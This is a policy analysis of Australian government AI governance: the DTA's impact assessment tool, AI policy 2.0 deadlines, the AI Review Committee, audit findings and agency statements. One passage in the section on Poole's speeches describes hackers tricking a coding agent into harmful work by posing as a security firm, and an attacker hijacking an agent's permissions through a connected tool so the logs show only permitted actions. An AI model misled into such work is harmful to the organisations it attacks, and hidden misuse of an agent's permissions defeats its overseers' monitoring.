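This removes the bottleneck. It also has a reasonable legal justification, because writing the content of legal advice into the form could waive the privilege that keeps it confidential, and a signed conclusion from a lawyer might come close to doing that. But legal teams had complained that the question was too vague. The DTA could have listed the specific laws a lawyer had to consider and kept a compulsory review for medium and high risks, with the advice itself on a separate file. Under the revised tool, an officer who doesn't realise that a project raises a legal problem is less likely to find out, which is the same weakness that affected the risk ratings.

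### Overlap with existing processes

Some agencies fitted the draft into their existing processes easily and thought it strengthened those processes. Others, especially large operational agencies with their own risk and assurance staff, found that parts of it duplicated work they already did. Even these agencies said the form helped them find risks their own processes had missed, so exempting them would have been a mistake.

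The DTA's remedy is to let an agency use its own process instead of the form. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires the internal process to include all the provisions of the revised tool, give the same or a higher result for both inherent and residual risk, and be open to revision when the tool changes. This should spare staff from entering the same information twice, but it won't reduce the analysis much, since they still have to cover everything in the tool. The condition about risk results is hard to verify unless an agency runs some projects through both processes, and the policy makes the agency responsible for ensuring that it is met.

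Sign-off was a smaller problem. Participants who sent assessments to their chief information officer found approval fairly straightforward, while those who sent them to executives in a policy or business area had to provide extra briefing. The revised tool replaces the executive sponsor with an "approving officer" and lets each agency decide where that person sits. However, the executives who needed more briefing may have been asking useful questions, and an agency that picks the quickest approver could lose those questions.

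Agencies also objected to repeating an assessment every time a system moved to a new stage, and the DTA changed the trigger to a material change in the system's scope, usage or operation. No agency had tried a reassessment under either rule. Some agencies did not want to go back and assess dozens of systems already in use, but the DTA refused to exempt them, arguing that a two-tier approach would undermine public trust.

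### A new name

The title was the easiest problem to fix. Participants confused the Pilot Australian Government AI assurance framework with the national framework, a very different document, so the DTA renamed its form the Australian Government AI impact assessment tool. The published version uses that name.

The new title is also more accurate. The DTA had come to see the form as a way to inform an agency's other checks, and it now states that the tool does not replace a comprehensive risk management plan. An agency that completes the form may still have to test the system, fix faults and monitor it in use.

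## What agencies must now do, and Poole's case for assurance

Version 2.0 of the AI policy, which took effect on 15 December 2025, requires most federal agencies to assess their riskier uses of AI. Assessment was previously optional, so the revised tool matters more than the draft did. According to the DTA's *Implementation* (2025), the policy binds all "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", a legal category that includes federal departments and agencies such as the tax office. The DTA encourages corporate entities to follow the policy but does not require them to.

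The defence portfolio and the national intelligence community are exempt from the policy, though they may adopt parts of it. The exemption covers only part of some agencies' work. The Department of Home Affairs, for instance, is exempt in its intelligence role, but a chatbot that answered customers' questions about visas would still need an assessment.

### From first screening to yearly review

While it is still designing a new use of AI, an agency must check whether the policy applies and document the answer. Under the criteria in the DTA's *Appendix A*, a use case is in scope if any of these is true:

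- its use, misuse or failure could do more than insignificant harm
- it will materially influence administrative decisions
- the public might deal with it directly, or feel significant effects from it, without a human reviewing its output
- its design involves personal, sensitive or security classified information
- the DTA directs that it is an elevated risk.

The draft tool's $10 million cost threshold has gone, and the criterion about data is new. The change brings cheap tools that handle private information into scope. The imaginary correspondence tool qualifies because letters contain personal details, regardless of how much harm it could do. Incidental uses such as grammar checkers stay outside the policy, and harmless early experiments remain exempt. For a general-purpose assistant such as Microsoft Copilot, the agency can either treat the whole product as one use case, at its highest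 level of risk, or treat each use separately.

An agency must start the impact assessment of an in-scope use at the design stage. Before deployment, it must finish the assessment and put the agreed safeguards in place. It must also enter the use case in an internal register, with its risk rating and the name of an accountable owner. Once the system is launched, the agency must monitor it and update the assessment after any material change.

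If a use case has a high inherent risk rating, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) also requires the team to report it to the accountable official in their own agency, the executive responsible for carrying out the AI policy. The report must include the reasons for the rating, the proposed safeguards and the residual risk. A board or senior executive must oversee the use case. The agency does not have to inform the DTA until it has decided to deploy the system. It must then report the use case to the DTA and set up a review at least every 12 months.

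The first new duty was for each agency to have a strategic position on adopting AI by 15 June 2026. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to begin assessments, set up registers and train all their staff. The DTA (2026) also expects them to have a process for AI incidents and a way for staff and the public to report safety concerns. They must assess any remaining existing uses by 30 April 2027.

In early December 2026, most of the new duties are still days from falling due. An agency that launched a tool in October without an assessment has apparently missed no deadline, provided it completes one by April.

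### The AI Review Committee

Finance minister Katy Gallagher announced the AI Review Committee in November 2025 as part of a wider plan for AI in the public service. The government went ahead with the committee even though the pilot, which had two high-risk cases, had produced no strong evidence for central oversight.

Before deployment, the committee advises on new uses whose residual risk is high and on any that an agency considers highly sensitive, complex or novel. It can also look at serious AI incidents after the agency has finished its own response. Its advice is not binding. The DTA (2026) named six members in June: DTA chief executive Chris Fechner (chair), the privacy commissioner, the national cyber security coordinator, the head of the AI Safety Institute, and senior officials from the public service commission and the tax office.

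All six work for the federal government. iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee* (2025) contrasted this choice with past governments, which often drew on private-sector experience for digital policy. The New South Wales committee, by contrast, includes both independent experts and public servants, according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*. State agencies must refer every system with a high or critical risk to it, although its advice is not binding either. Poole (2025) wrote that federal agencies would send high-risk uses to the national committee, but the AI policy's duties for such uses do not include referral.

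Poole argued that the committee would bring scrutiny from several disciplines and from across government to decisions about high-risk AI. This is a good argument, because a single agency may handle a high-risk project only every few years and have no privacy or security specialist who has seen anything like it, while a central committee can apply lessons from one project to the next. But it can do this only for the projects it reviews, and which projects it reviews depends on how agencies rate their own residual risk.

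Even with the daily skim, the correspondence tool's residual risk is high if the team counts a year's messages, so the project should go to the committee. If the team counts one message at a time, the residual risk is only medium, and the team could switch the tool on without asking the committee. It would still have to tell the DTA about the tool because the inherent risk is high.

The committee's advice "does not transfer accountability away from agencies", Poole (2026) told the chairs of agencies' audit committees in July. This position is sound because executives would have less reason to examine a system closely themselves if their agency could point to the committee's approval after something went wrong.

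### Why Poole thinks safeguards help agencies move faster

Poole developed a broader argument about assurance in speeches between August 2025 and August 2026. At the Tech in Gov conference in August 2025, Poole (2025) began with the subject of speed, borrowing a metaphor from Liming Zhu of Data61, who had said that brakes help people go faster.

On this view, a team will be more willing to start a system if it knows it can stop it. A year later, Poole (2026) gave a more practical version of the argument: "Governance should make the safe path the easy path." If approval is slow, staff will find workarounds, and some will create risks the agency cannot see.

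The later version is stronger because it identifies a mechanism and implies a limit on paperwork. To support the claim about speed, Poole gave examples of useful AI, such as the National Library transcribing an hour of recorded speech in 90 seconds, but did not compare agencies with strong safeguards to agencies without them.

Agencies remain responsible for the AI they buy from suppliers. As Poole put it in July 2026, "we cannot buy our way out of public responsibility". One check before deployment is not enough, because a system's behaviour can drift and staff can adopt tools that nobody approved. Poole wanted audit committees to have a live view of which tools staff use and who owns the risks. Poole also warned that agencies often estimate the cost of AI only once, at the pilot stage, and leave out later monitoring and maintenance.

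The AI policy only partly meets this standard. It requires agencies to monitor every in-scope use, but requires a yearly review only for uses with a high inherent risk. Poole said in August that suppliers' updates can now arrive within hours, and called for audit trails, testing and the ability to reverse a change. Yet under the policy, agencies "should" watch for suppliers' changes but are not required to. If a supplier replaced the model behind the correspondence tool overnight, the agency might not realise that its test results no longer applied.

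AI agents, which can take actions as well as produce text, complicate matters further. In April, Poole (2026) asked who or what has authority to act, for whom and under what conditions. If the correspondence tool could also close cases, a wrong label would end someone's request instead of delaying it, and the agency would need to know who had given the tool that power and how to undo the result.

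In July, Poole described a purchasing agent with access to contracts and payments. An attacker who compromised a lesser tool connected to it might inherit its permissions, and the logs would show only a trusted system doing permitted things. Poole also cited a real case from late 2025, in which state-sponsored hackers persuaded an Anthropic coding tool that they worked for a legitimate security firm and used it against about 30 organisations. This shows that people can trick an agent into harmful work, but it is weaker evidence for the purchasing scenario, because the hackers operated the tool themselves rather than hijacking a victim's agent.

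The DTA plans an addendum on agents to its AI technical standard. Agencies do not have to follow that standard, so the addendum alone would not require them to answer Poole's questions.

### What auditors found

The tax office is a hard test of whether internal rules produce assurance. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found that the tax office's arrangements for governing, developing and monitoring its AI were only partly effective. The tax office had 43 models of its own in production in May 2024. iTnews' *ATO's AI models draw deep scrutiny* describes one that estimates how likely a person's work-related expense claims are to break the rules.

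The tax office's data ethics framework already required assessments, but in August 2024, 74% of its models in production did not have a completed assessment. Auditors also found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 models the office had deployed between July 2023 and mid-May 2024. The office agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations and was working on a common approach to monitoring, due by December 2026.

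Poole concluded that having a framework is different from having evidence that it works. The audit fully supports this, but it also weakens the brakes metaphor, since the tax office deployed 14 models in under a year without the safeguards that supposedly make speed possible. The audit should also worry the DTA, whose own policy relies on agencies completing compulsory assessments.

Poole also said that the tax office was ahead of most agencies because its arrangements were mature enough to audit. The auditors, however, said they chose it for its extensive use of technology. Poole may still be right that the office was ahead. A later ANAO report found that only 27% of entities had internal policies on assurance over their use of AI in 2023–24.

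That later report, from 2026, covers IP Australia, which handles patents and took part in the DTA's pilot. Auditors judged its use of AI in the patent process largely effective. But across the agency, only 13 of 30 AI tools had completed and endorsed risk assessments, five had drafts and 12 had nothing documented. The agency had paused its retrospective assessments in April while it reviewed its governance, and it had not begun the periodic reviews its own policy required. Its records also omitted six commercial generative AI tools it held licences for.

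These gaps do not necessarily breach version 2.0, because some of the tools may be out of scope and the deadline for existing uses is still months away. But Poole should have described them more plainly. When she praised IP Australia in August as an example of a learning culture, she mentioned only "opportunities to make controls more robust", although twelve tools had no risk assessment.

### What Parliament asked for

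Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit had called for firmer rules in *Proceed with Caution*, a report tabled in February 2025. In the chair's foreword, Linda Burney described members' "very grave concern" that AI would outpace the government's ability to govern it.

The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit's *List of recommendations* has four items. The committee wanted the annual public service census to include questions on how staff use AI, and it wanted separate official guidance for different kinds of AI. It also wanted a working group, within 12 months, to consider legislation, mandatory rules for the public sector and who should enforce them. Finally, it proposed a permanent parliamentary committee whose approval the government would need before changing its rules on public-sector AI.

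Version 2.0 supplies many of the mandatory rules but does much less to enforce them, because agencies judge for themselves whether a use is in scope and how risky it is. The proposed parliamentary committee would have brought in people with no stake in an agency's project, though requiring its approval for every amendment could have left the rules badly out of date. The ANAO noted that the government had not responded to the report by June 2026.

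### What agencies' public statements show

Agencies must publish statements about their use of AI, and a website called the APS AI Tracker records changes to their wording. AI models write the tracker's summaries, so some of its labels may be wrong. The examples here are not a representative sample.

Some agencies moved earlier than others. By March 2026, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*, the corporate regulator reported a register with named owners and an assessment process that incorporated the DTA's tool. The tracker's *Department of Social Services* shows that the department listed most duties as "in development" early in the year. By July the department described its register and system of owners as "substantially implemented", but in September the tracker still labelled the register as planned.

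Compliance with the June deadline is harder to judge. The aged care regulator had promised to add its strategic position to its statement by 15 June, but the APS AI Tracker's *Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission* first recorded the change on 28 September. The regulator may have finished the strategy on time and updated the web page late.

A few agencies removed commitments when they updated their statements. In February, the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs* recorded that the department had disclosed new uses of AI but dropped its promises to review the statement annually and monitor usage. The communications regulator replaced its steering committee's regular review of medium- and high-risk projects with periodic monitoring, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Australian Communications and Media Authority*. These changes leave the public with less to hold the agencies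 to, though the safeguards may still be in place.

Even a perfect statement would be weak evidence that an agency complies, because the registers are internal and outsiders can't see what the agency has left off. IP Australia updated its statement in February 2026, the same year auditors found the gaps in its assessments. Registers can also be incomplete. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reported that all ten New South Wales agencies in a state audit kept a register, but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed.

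### Who checks the agencies' answers

Critics can fairly object that agencies still assess their own use of AI. The DTA (2025) allows the officer who completes an assessment to come from the business area that is introducing the AI. That officer may know the work best, but may also want the project to go ahead. If the officer underrates the risk, the DTA receives no report on the project and the AI Review Committee gives no advice on it.

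The DTA replies that responsibility has to stay with the agency. In its account of the new committee, Poole said that agencies "remain responsible for identifying, assessing, managing and monitoring" their risks. She told the audit committee chairs that independent assurance was their job, and urged them to get involved early, bring in specialists where they lacked expertise, and test whether safeguards were working.

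This reply explains who should answer for a system, but it doesn't show that agencies' risk ratings are right. Outside checking need not take responsibility away from an agency. When the ANAO examined the tax office's models, the tax office remained accountable for them. Audit committees could do some of this checking, provided they look at low-rated projects as well as those management brings to them.

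The ANAO cannot do all of this work. Its IP Australia audit cost about $450,000, and it is still developing the ability to test AI tools in technical depth. A cheaper option would be for the DTA to draw a random sample of completed assessments each year, including low-risk ones, and have independent specialists rate the same projects without seeing the agencies' answers. Agencies would remain responsible, and the DTA would learn how often they miss a serious risk.
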